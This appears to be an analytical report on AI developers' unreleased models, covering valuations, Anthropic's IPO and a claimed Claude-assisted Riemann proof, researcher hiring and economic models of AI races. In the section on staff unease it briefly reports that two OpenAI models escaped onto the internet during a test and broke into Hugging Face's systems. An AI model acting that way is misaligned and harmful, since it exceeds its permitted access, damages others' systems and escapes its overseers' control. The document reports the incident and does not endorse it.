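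| Anthropic | Early 2024 | $18.4 billion | About $0.1 billion | 184 | Anthropic's chief executive, later |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 44 | Press report, unnamed source |
| Anthropic | Sept 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 20 Nov 2026 | $1.6 trillion | $81 billion | 20 | Regulatory filings |

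Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the best-known unreleased model of the year, in April 2026. Between September 2025 and November 2026, the company's valuation rose almost ninefold, while its revenue run rate rose about sixteenfold. Investors may have liked Mythos, but they didn't pay more for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue after the announcement.

OpenAI's valuation-to-revenue ratio seems to rise between October 2025 and March 2026. Part of the apparent rise comes from dividing an October valuation by revenue that OpenAI didn't expect to reach until December. Dividing by October's revenue would give a higher starting ratio and a smaller rise, if any.

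The choice of revenue figure can matter a great deal. Asianet Newsable's December 2025 article *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* gave two figures for Anthropic's revenue that year, $7 billion in a table and $4.2 billion in the text. At the article's $180 billion valuation, investors were paying either 26 or 43 times revenue. Private valuations are also rough, because they are usually calculated by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, even though the newest shares often carry extra protection if the company does badly.

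The ratio of valuation to sales could fall even if investors still cared about future models, because it normally falls as a company grows and less of its growth is still to come. Investors in November 2026 were also paying a lot for future growth. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), Anthropic's valuation was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. At a valuation of about $1.6 trillion, that implies sales of about $40 billion. If investors would pay ten times sales for the same company with no growth ahead of it, $400 billion of the valuation would be for its present business and the other $1.2 trillion for growth.

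Some of that growth could come from models already on sale. The Business Times' *Anthropic slides 9.1% to shrink IPO gain as AI trade unravels* reported that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, compared with about 1,500 in 2025. Investors could expect more customers like these without having any opinion about Anthropic's unreleased models. But rivals overtake a model within months, so few investors can have expected Anthropic to keep growing for years on Fable 5.2. They were surely paying for its successors too, though they knew little about them.

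### What share prices show

For companies with traded shares, researchers can measure investors' reaction to an announcement directly, in what they call an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved that day without the news and subtract this from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return.

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share price usually moves with the market. If β is 1.5, the price tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. Researchers estimate β from months of earlier prices. They then average the abnormal returns over many announcements, so unrelated news about individual companies largely cancels out.

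Alina Sorescu, Venkatesh Shankar and Tarun Kushwaha applied this method to preannouncements in *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value* (2007). They found that in the first few days share prices rose only for firms that gave specific information about the product. Over a longer period the average return was positive, and higher for firms that kept investors informed of the product's progress. The short-term result fits the theory of cheap talk, in which vague claims do not influence investors. The longer-term result suggests that part of the reward comes later, as investors see the firm getting closer to selling something. A developer that never meant to release its model could not count on that part.

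In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 firms that announced a delay to a new product and found that the news cut their market value by 5.25% on average. OpenAI had no traded shares when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can say whether its investors reacted the same way.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so its share price can show how investors react to AI announcements. On 8 February 2023, its shares fell 7.7% after reporters noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, a chatbot that Google had announced two days earlier and opened only to testers. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell about 1.7% that day. If Alphabet's shares normally move in line with the index, about 6 percentage points of the fall were specific to Alphabet. On 7 December 2023, the day after Google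 announced Gemini and published its misleading demonstration video, the shares rose 5.3%, compared with 1.4% for the Nasdaq.

Investors evidently reacted to models that few outsiders had tried. But some may have sold Alphabet shares after the Bard announcement because Microsoft had presented a new version of Bing, built on OpenAI's technology, the day before the shares fell. Google also put a mid-sized version of Gemini into Bard on the day it announced Gemini in December, so that announcement was partly a release. Two cases are too few for these complications to average out.

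The Mythos leak appears to have lowered other companies' share prices. On 27 March 2026, the day after Fortune described Anthropic's draft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, each fell by more than 5%. The whole market also fell that day, but by less. Investors seem to have feared that a model so good at finding flaws would replace some of what these companies sell. They seem to have taken the leaked claims seriously even though Anthropic had published no scores and customers couldn't buy the model. Anthropic gained nothing directly from the fall. Eleven days later, it named both companies as partners with access to Mythos Preview.

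### Anthropic's first week on the stock market

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first developer of frontier AI models to list its shares, selling them at $83 each in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. Investors asked for seven times as many shares as were available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO*. The offering eventually raised $93.5 billion, and Anthropic and its founders sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the same time.

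The next day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed in a post that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

| Date | Share price | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | About 5% lower in trading after the close |
| Friday 20 November | Closed at $88.30 | Alpöge posted his claim; the Nasdaq fell 5.3% |
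| Saturday 21 November | No trading | Volunteers certified the proof |
| Monday 23 November | Closed at about $87.50 | AI shares rallied |
| Tuesday 24 November | Fell to $82.78 in early trading | News of share sales by Anthropic's leaders |

The Monday price is an estimate based on a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, which said that $82.78 was 5.4% below the previous close.

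### A proof from an unreleased Claude

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, prime numbers are spread as evenly as possible. The conjecture is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems.

Anthropic had already published a smaller result about the same function. Claude found that result after someone asked it to tackle the hypothesis itself. Alpöge was one of two Anthropic mathematicians who examined the work, and one of the pair who fell out with OpenAI over credit for the Navier–Stokes work in September.

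Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery*. He says he steered it towards a promising approach and that it "far outpaced" him near the end. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. In *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the Hindustan Times expected reviewers to need weeks to confirm that the code proved the right statement and contained no hidden assumptions.

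Volunteers needed about a day to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For the Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians had to ask whether OpenAI's formal statement matched the official problem. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had checked the wording long before anyone had a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. A bug in one checker might let a false proof through, but the others are unlikely to have the same bug.

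The proof has since become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published one version of about 300,000 lines and another of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one the next day. He is writing an explanation for human readers with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but several steps in his 265-page draft still lack a readable proof.

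Alpöge falsely said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets widely reported the figure as fact. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that he later called it a joke and apologised. The false page count does not affect the Lean code.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules also require a two-year wait after publication. The proof is very probably correct, but nobody yet fully understands it.

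### Was the timing deliberate?

Alpöge published the historic result on Anthropic's second day of trading, and a company trying to support a falling share price might well have chosen that timing. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical reading was false. By his account, the proof came together late on the Sunday before the listing. He then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he could announce it, and learned that there was "a constraint to respect", probably the legal limits on what a company can say while it is selling shares. He said he published on the Friday because he couldn't bear to wait any longer.

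Most of the evidence supports him. Anthropic had already sold its shares at $83, so a higher price on Friday would not have increased what it received for them. To raise more money from the proof, the company would have done best to announce it before setting the price, though that would have meant publicising a result nobody outside had checked. Alpöge also posted the statement on his own website without mentioning it on social media, an unlikely choice if he wanted to reach investors.

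Other people could still have gained from a higher price. Some current and former employees could sell about 300 million shares immediately, while most companies make staff wait for months, according to *The blame game has begun over Anthropic's turbulent trading debut*, by Wall Street Journal reporters in the Hindustan Times. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than 3.37 million shares to the banks underwriting the sale for over $280 million, or about $83 a share. They therefore seem to have received the offer price regardless of Friday's trading. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at Anthropic timed the announcement to sell shares.

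### Did the proof affect the share price?

Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% on the day the proof was claimed. They might have fallen further without it, but an event study can't test this because the shares had been trading for only one day. It takes months of prices to estimate beta, which measures how much a share tends to move with the market.

The answer depends heavily on Anthropic's beta, the missing number. The Nasdaq fell 5.28% that Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. Anthropic's abnormal return was −3.8% with a beta of 1, −1.2% with a beta of 1.5, and +1.5% with a beta of 2. All three betas are plausible for a young AI company, so the proof could appear to have either hurt or helped Anthropic.

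Comparing Anthropic with other AI companies doesn't narrow this down much. Its 9.1% fall was ordinary for an AI company that day. Amazon fell 3.9% and Meta 5.9%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 12.1% and 16.1%. Nvidia fell 13.8%, but it had also lost its chief executive that month. Investors were worried about the cost of data centres, a likely rise in interest rates and political opposition to building more computing capacity.

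About half of the fall in Anthropic's share price came before the claim. The shares were already down around 5% in trading after Thursday's close, when only a small group had heard about the proof.

Investors were also still working out what the shares were worth. The shares had opened 34% above the offer price, and one hedge-fund manager wondered whether the banks had let them open too high. Around 60% of the firms that asked for shares at $83 got none, by some estimates, and many of them were unwilling to pay more in a falling market. Employees were selling, and the underwriters had used up an option that would have let them support the price by buying shares back. New listings often behave like this, with or without news of a mathematical proof. Facebook fell below its offer price on its second day of trading in 2012.

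Monday is a slightly better test, because by then investors could read the volunteers' certificate, whereas on Friday they had only Alpöge's word. Anthropic's shares slipped by about 1% on Monday, even though Nvidia reinstated Huang and AI shares rallied. If investors thought the proof was worth a great deal, this was their first chance to buy shares with good evidence that it was correct. But Huang's return may have hurt Anthropic, because he favours open models that compete with Claude. Employees could also still sell their shares, which may have lowered the price.

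Monday's trading is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still be worth a lot of money. At a valuation of $1.6 trillion, a 1% gain is worth $16 billion, more than five times the total Safe Superintelligence had raised by the end of 2025. Nobody could detect a 1% gain in a week when the price moved by several percent a day for other reasons. Researchers would need dozens of announcements by listed developers, spread over quieter months, but most of the leading developers' famous claims came before their shares were traded on a stock exchange.

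Investors also had good reasons not to react much. They couldn't tell from the proof how many customers would pay for a model with such abilities, what it would cost to run or when Anthropic would sell it. Fund managers who spoke to reporters that week talked about valuations, interest rates and data centres. People who build AI models were more impressed. Several in San Francisco told the Wall Street Journal that they had largely ignored the fall in the shares because they were preoccupied with the proof.

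## Do unreleased models help recruit and keep researchers?

AI developers compete for researchers almost as fiercely as for money, and having an unreleased model probably helps them attract some. But no study appears to isolate the effect of announcing one. According to the best hiring figures, Anthropic was already well ahead of its rivals before it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### What could a researcher gain?

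Employees can use the strongest models before anyone else. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public could use a model of its class. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August 2026, eleven days before the date on the proof. Its progress surprised even the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

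Early access matters most to people who build AI, because a better model can write their code and run their experiments. A developer's employees get this benefit by using the model internally, whether or not the developer announces it. Releasing the model gives researchers at universities and small companies the same tool, so a developer becomes a slightly more attractive employer by keeping a strong model to itself.

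Researchers can also get credit for what an unreleased model does, as Levent Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis. Some want to work at whichever company they think is ahead. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that status and ambition can matter as much as money to people who believe their work may decide who develops transformative AI first.

Many researchers also receive shares, and a developer's reputation affects what those are worth. A successful announcement should help more with keeping staff than with hiring, because people who already hold shares gain when the price rises, while new recruits don't unless they expect it to keep rising. For example, if a company offers a recruit $1 million in shares just after an announcement has doubled the share price, the recruit gets half as many shares as the same offer would have bought before the announcement.

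### What researchers say they want

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed people who had recently earned AI doctorates at leading American universities. Between 64% and 70% rated each of four factors as extremely important in a job: room to grow, good colleagues, interesting technical problems and the freedom to pursue their own research. About half said the same of salary. Access to computing power and data ranked near the bottom.

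Only 254 people, 11% of those invited, answered between November 2019 and January 2020. Computing power has since become much more important. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 relayed a report by The Information that several well-known professors had left for AI companies in 2026, mainly for the computing power. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected that most colleagues on temporary leave would stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up such resources and return to students with little equipment.

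*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. Earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while those for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000 (all in 2015 dollars). Researchers who moved permanently to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia, and published 65% fewer papers a year.

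That loss is a particular problem for a developer with an unreleased model, because it may have to stop staff from publishing to keep the model's methods secret. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), researchers in universities and industry named freedom as a main reason for choosing where to work. By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Its hiring position has weakened since 2023, and the data firm Zeki suspects that the publishing rules are partly responsible. Current and former staff also blamed cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

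Some engineers presumably want many people to use what they build, and would dislike working on a model that never goes on sale. But the researchers who have complained publicly mostly objected to their company's focus on products and users. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI to pursue riskier ideas than he thought possible at a company focused on measures such as user growth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Criddle (2026), in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, reported that other senior staff had left for similar reasons. These people might welcome a company that released less. Researchers who want users have little reason to complain, since nearly every large developer sells its models.

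### Who is winning the competition for staff?

Two firms have published figures on hiring and departures. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The table combines the retention rates in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* with the Zeki data reported by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

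| Developer | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

Anthropic's figure of 22 is partly a result of its rapid growth. A company that is expanding quickly hires many people for each one who leaves, even if people leave at an ordinary rate:

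arrivals ÷ departures = 1 + growth rate ÷ departure rate.

If Anthropic grew by 152% in 2025 and hired 22 people for each one who left, its departures that year equalled about 7% of the staff it started with, compared with about 21% at OpenAI. If Anthropic had grown only as fast as OpenAI, with the same number of departures, it would still have hired about 14 people for each one who left. Anthropic therefore does seem to have kept its researchers better, though the growth rates are averages over several years and may not match 2025 exactly.

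SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire (2025) attributed some of this to Anthropic being the fashionable new company and DeepMind having a larger, longer-serving staff.

These Anthropic figures predate the company's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the model can't have affected them. OpenAI had shown Sora, o3 and its Olympiad model before customers could use them, yet it kept a smaller share of its staff than Anthropic did. Such announcements may still have helped OpenAI keep staff, since the companies differ in many other ways, but any benefit was too small to put it ahead of Anthropic.

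Anthropic didn't offer a model to customers until March 2023, so nearly everyone in SignalFire's group joined before the company had a product to sell. A developer can evidently attract good researchers before it releases anything. But these recruits stayed while Anthropic became a large business, so their retention is poor evidence of how long people would work for a company that never released a model.

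The DeepMind data are more useful for the period after April. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A monthly breakdown might show whether more people chose Anthropic after it announced Mythos Preview, but Anthropic was also preparing to go public that summer.

Famous results don't seem to make researchers more or less likely to leave. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had 29 authors, and 13 have since left DeepMind, a rate of about 11% a year. SignalFire's retention rate for DeepMind implies that about 12% of recent hires in general leave each year.

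### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta tried to catch up with its rivals in the summer of 2025 by spending heavily on recruits, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed. It brought in Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI to lead a new "superintelligence" group and began offering deals worth at least $100 million, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple.

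Dario Amodei refused to match these offers at Anthropic. According to OODA Loop, he said that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that his staff were staying anyway. His refusal is less impressive given that Anthropic's valuation rose more than twentyfold between March 2025 and its stock-market debut in November 2026. Even after allowing for new shares, many of the people who turned Meta down have probably made a lot of money.

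Meta showed that a developer without a leading model can still hire well if it pays enough, though it may have more trouble keeping the people it hires. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers had joined Meta over the previous year for each one who left, and Zeki put the ratio for the whole of 2025 at three to one. But several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

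Early access to OpenAI's models did not keep everyone there either. Luke Metz, one of the Thinking Machines founders who joined OpenAI in January 2026, had moved to Meta by late August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). OpenAI was then about to launch GPT-6 Astra, which its staff were already using. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left one of the world's best-equipped laboratories to start a company, although he raised $1.1 billion for it.

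### What recruits say about internal models

None of the prominent recruits of 2026 discussed here has publicly cited an unreleased model as the reason for joining. In July, minutes after receiving a Fields Medal, University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had already co-written a paper on how AI might kill most or all of humanity. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is a company that builds the models.

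Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic because he expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative" and wanted to return to research. His new team will use Claude to speed up the early stage of training, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines for OpenAI, reportedly to work on AI that improves AI. Both jobs would benefit from the strongest internal models, so early access may have attracted them, but neither researcher has said so publicly.

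Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in June, argued that people can't properly see the frontier of AI without "going in", because companies make important decisions out of public view. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) suggests that access may tempt outside experts even more than money, though the pay is also high. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science.

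Released models can impress scientists too. Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who now works at OpenAI, solved a 42-year-old problem in three evenings with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. He had spent more than 40 hours on it without AI. Anyone with a subscription can try a released model on their own work and then apply for a job, but people outside the company can only read about an unreleased one.

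### Unease about powerful models

Staff who see a powerful model early may also be frightened by it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one, had escaped onto the internet during a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and soon passed 1,200.

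Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter and that both companies welcomed it. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. Employees risk little by signing a letter their boss has signed, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many were uneasy enough to leave.

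Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September is stronger evidence, because he gave up shares that had not yet vested. He had trained models for three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He kept his OpenAI shares, but after people mocked him for it, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to AFP's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

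David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation, also resigned publicly that autumn. He had joined in 2023, sceptical of both the grandest hopes and the worst fears for AI. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reported that after three years he could no longer dismiss the warnings of catastrophe. By November some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models.

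Zeki compiled its data in August, so the data can't show whether many others followed Coxon and Robinson. Fear of AI also doesn't always drive people away from AI companies. Tsimerman publicly welcomed the July letter days after announcing that he would join OpenAI.

Announcements may have discouraged some mathematicians from joining AI companies. After the Navier–Stokes proof, more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the companies' rush to solve famous problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Young mathematicians who admire the signatories may now be more reluctant to join OpenAI, however good its internal model is.

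### Would a private demonstration work as well?

A developer can impress a candidate without telling the public about a model, by letting them try it under a confidentiality agreement. The candidate will learn far more from an afternoon of testing the model on their own problems than from a benchmark score. Current employees don't need the demonstration, so an announcement can help keep them only by affecting their status and the value of their shares.

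An announcement mainly helps a developer reach more people, which is of little use in hiring well-known AI researchers. Developers already know who these researchers are, and most of the people Aiken and colleagues surveyed had been approached by a recruiter at some point. Researchers also follow colleagues they trust. Mira Murati brought about 20 former OpenAI employees to Thinking Machines, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. An announcement is more likely to help recruit economists, biologists or students who had never considered working for an AI company.

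Demonstrating a model privately to candidates is risky because many of them work for rivals and may stay there. Candidates can also reveal their current employer's secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get secrets out of prospective hires. A developer may therefore prefer to publish a proof or a set of scores that it can discuss with anyone. It could still show the model to candidates who have accepted an offer in principle.

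Developers could measure how an announcement affects recruitment, because they know how many people apply each week, how many accept offers and which candidates saw an unreleased model beforehand. If applications rose after an announcement but acceptance rates stayed the same among people who had already tried the model, the announcement would only have reached more people. No developer appears to have published such figures.

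## How do rival developers respond?

A developer that hears a rival's capability claim can give up or change direction, work faster, or respond with a claim of its own. The leading AI developers have mostly worked faster or made claims of their own. It is hard to find a case of one giving up because of an announcement, although economists have given that response a lot of attention.

### Bad news can encourage a laggard

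When a rival succeeds first, a project becomes less valuable to a developer that is behind, because the developer can no longer be first. But the developer also learns that the project can succeed. The economist Jay Pil Choi pointed out in 1991 that the second effect can be stronger.

Suppose a developer is considering a $20 million project that would be worth $60 million if it finished first. It thinks the approach has a 30% chance of working, so the expected return is $18 million and the developer doesn't start. A rival then announces that the approach works. Finishing second would be worth only $30 million, but the developer now puts its chance of success at 80%. The expected return is now $24 million, so the developer starts work. If finishing second were worth $20 million, the expected return would be $16 million and the developer still wouldn't start.

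Giving up therefore makes sense when the winner takes nearly everything or when a developer that is behind can't afford to finish. A drug patent can give the winner nearly the whole market, but a chatbot's customers can switch to a rival's model within minutes, so coming second is still worthwhile. Lack of money has led some companies to give up. Character.AI, a chatbot company, stopped training its own large models in 2024, but it blamed the expense, not any one announcement.

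A rival developer can respond with a claim of its own, which takes little effort if it already has a strong result it hasn't announced. The claim is most useful when investors, recruits or large customers are about to choose between the two companies. A rival can also make a claim while it speeds up its own work, or to gain time when it has nothing ready.

### When should a leader show its progress?

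Preannouncement can keep a rival out of a market, and a leader might hope to end a research race the same way. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, worked out when that hope is reasonable. Two firms first do research and then decide whether to pay for development. Research gives each firm a result *x* between 0 and 1, and its finished product will be worth (1 + *x*)/2 on average. If both firms finish, competition cuts each one's earnings to a fraction α of that value. A firm that is sure its rival will finish goes ahead only if

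α × (1 + *x*)/2 ≥ *c*,

where *c* is the cost of development.

The leader gets its result first and can disclose it at a tiny cost. A leader that planned to quit wouldn't bother, so disclosure proves that the leader is staying in the race. But a follower with a worse result can learn from the disclosure and close a share *s* of the gap between them.

Take α = 0.8, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5. Solving Gill's equations for these values gives the following strategy for the leader.

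| Leader's result | What the leader does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Quits |
| 0.18 to 0.31 | Continues and discloses |
| Above 0.31 | Continues in secret |

A follower that hears nothing can't tell whether the leader has quit, so it continues with any result above about 0.19. After a disclosure, it needs 0.25 to continue. If a follower has 0.2 and the leader discloses 0.25, the follower improves to 0.225. That is still too low, so it quits. If the leader disclosed 0.9, the follower would improve to 0.55 and stay in the race with a much better product. A leader with an excellent result therefore does better by keeping it secret.

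The leader also stays silent if development is so cheap that the follower will continue whatever it hears. If competition is strong and costs are moderate, silence discourages the follower as well as disclosure would, because the follower assumes the leader is continuing. Disclosure discourages the follower most reliably when development is expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to quit over one result, so by Gill's reasoning neither gains much by trying to frighten the other. Yet both have publicised their best work. One explanation is that they disclose very little of how they did it. In Gill's model, the leader discloses even excellent results if *s* is small enough. Another explanation is that they are addressing an audience other than their rivals. Gill cites Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in which a firm accepts helping its rivals because disclosure convinces financial markets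 that its research is promising.

Larger rewards should make developers more secretive. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) found that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs that would speed up everyone's work. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that are unsure how hard the first stage of research is. Knowledge passes between them only if one solves that stage soon after the race begins. OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern. It described GPT-2's design in a paper in 2019, but left the size and training method out of its GPT-4 report in 2023, citing competition as well as safety.

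### *Racing to the Precipice*

Announcements may also affect how carefully rivals work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

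Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, two teams both choose full safety if neither knows even its own capability, because a small cut in safety has too little chance of changing who wins to justify the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team takes more risks because it expects to be behind.

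If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4, for example, the weaker team could abandon safety and score 1.4. To match that score, the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.2. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
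|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 10% | 0% |

Knowing a rival's progress is dangerous when competitors are close but reassuring when they are far apart. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 0% when teams know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public.

Public information can be safer than private information. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, so that losing matters less and cutting safety matters more, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private. Ignorance is still the safest, at 50%.

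The leading AI developers have similar scores on Artificial Analysis's index, so the first row of the table looks more like their situation. But the teams in the model learn the exact truth about each other and race only once, for a prize that one of them wins outright. A developer learns much less from a rival's benchmark scores, and it can try again with its next AI model.

### Luck and exaggeration

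The better team doesn't always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to states developing dangerous technologies. A state that is ahead after subtracting its safety effort wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50.

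In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, a close rival gains too little by cutting safety, and the benefit of discovering large gaps matters more. They expect *m* to be high when researchers know which steps lead to success. By that reasoning, an announcement that reveals a working method could make a race more dangerous even if it doesn't reveal who is ahead.

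Emery-Xu and colleagues include a Soviet bluff among their historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would conclude that it was too far behind to compete. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles. The United States sped up its own programme. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The researchers suggest that the Americans might not have raced if the Soviets had backed up their claim. This is speculative, since a country that could afford to catch up might have tried anyway, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957.

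No published model appears to deal specifically with bluffing between AI developers, though *Racing to Ruin* (2026) comes close. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms want to stop developing more powerful AI if their rivals stop too. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. Withholding a model would not reassure a rival, because the developer might still be training the next one. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind, though its players risk much less than a company does.

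### How soon did others match o1?

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It trained the model to work through a problem at length before answering. It also published scores for the stronger full version of o1, which customers couldn't use until December. Other developers soon had reasoning models of their own.

| Developer and model | First available | Days after o1-preview |
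|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

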